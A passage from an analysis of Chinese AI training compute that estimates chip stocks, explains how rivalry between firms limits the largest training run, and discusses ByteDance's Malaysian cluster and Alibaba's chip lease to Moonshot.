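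Good training chips are scarcer. The H800s and smuggled chips in ChinaTalk's count total about 570,000 H100e. A company with a fifth of those could put at most 114,000 H100e on one job, and only if it stopped using them for everything else. That maximum is just over the 2024 benchmark and less than half of the largest American site. ByteDance may well have fewer smuggled chips than that share would imply, because it has an overseas business to protect.

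Rivalry between companies can limit the largest training run even when every data centre is well run. The largest run's share of the country's chips equals the share its developer owns or rents, multiplied by the fraction of those chips it can spare for one model. If five companies each hold a fifth of the chips and can each spare half, the largest run uses a tenth of the national total. Even with perfect networks and full utilisation, raising that share would take a merger, a government order or a very large lease.

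ChinaTalk estimates that AI training in China totals 298 million H100e-hours a year, spread thinly across five large developers, ten medium-sized ones, five state or military bodies and various makers of video, image and driving models. At 40% of peak performance, that total would provide about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to train one model of roughly frontier size if every developer gave up its own models for a year.

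The Malaysian cluster suggests that this yearly total is already out of date or too low. Its 90,000 H100e would provide about 790 million chip-hours a year and could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about 160 days. One large lease could therefore provide ByteDance with more compute than pooling every other company's training time, which helps explain why it went to Malaysia instead of looking for partners at home.

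American companies are rivals too, but rivalry harms them less because they have more compute to divide. A company with a tenth of the American total would have 1.5 million H100e, while a company with a fifth of the Chinese total has 360,000. More chips would therefore ease the effects of rivalry in China even if companies didn't cooperate.

A lack of money could stop the largest companies from buying the compute they need. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. For the first time on record, all three spent more cash than they took in, according to Everlyn and colleagues.

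Alibaba's lease to Moonshot shows that rivals can share chips, since Moonshot's Kimi competes with Alibaba's Qwen. But the lease divided Alibaba's chips between two teams. Kimi beat Qwen on several benchmarks, and some disappointed Alibaba employees pointed out that both teams had comparable resources for training. Alibaba might have been able to train one model about twice as large if it had given all the chips to one team, but it would have had to choose that team in advance and would very likely have chosen its own.
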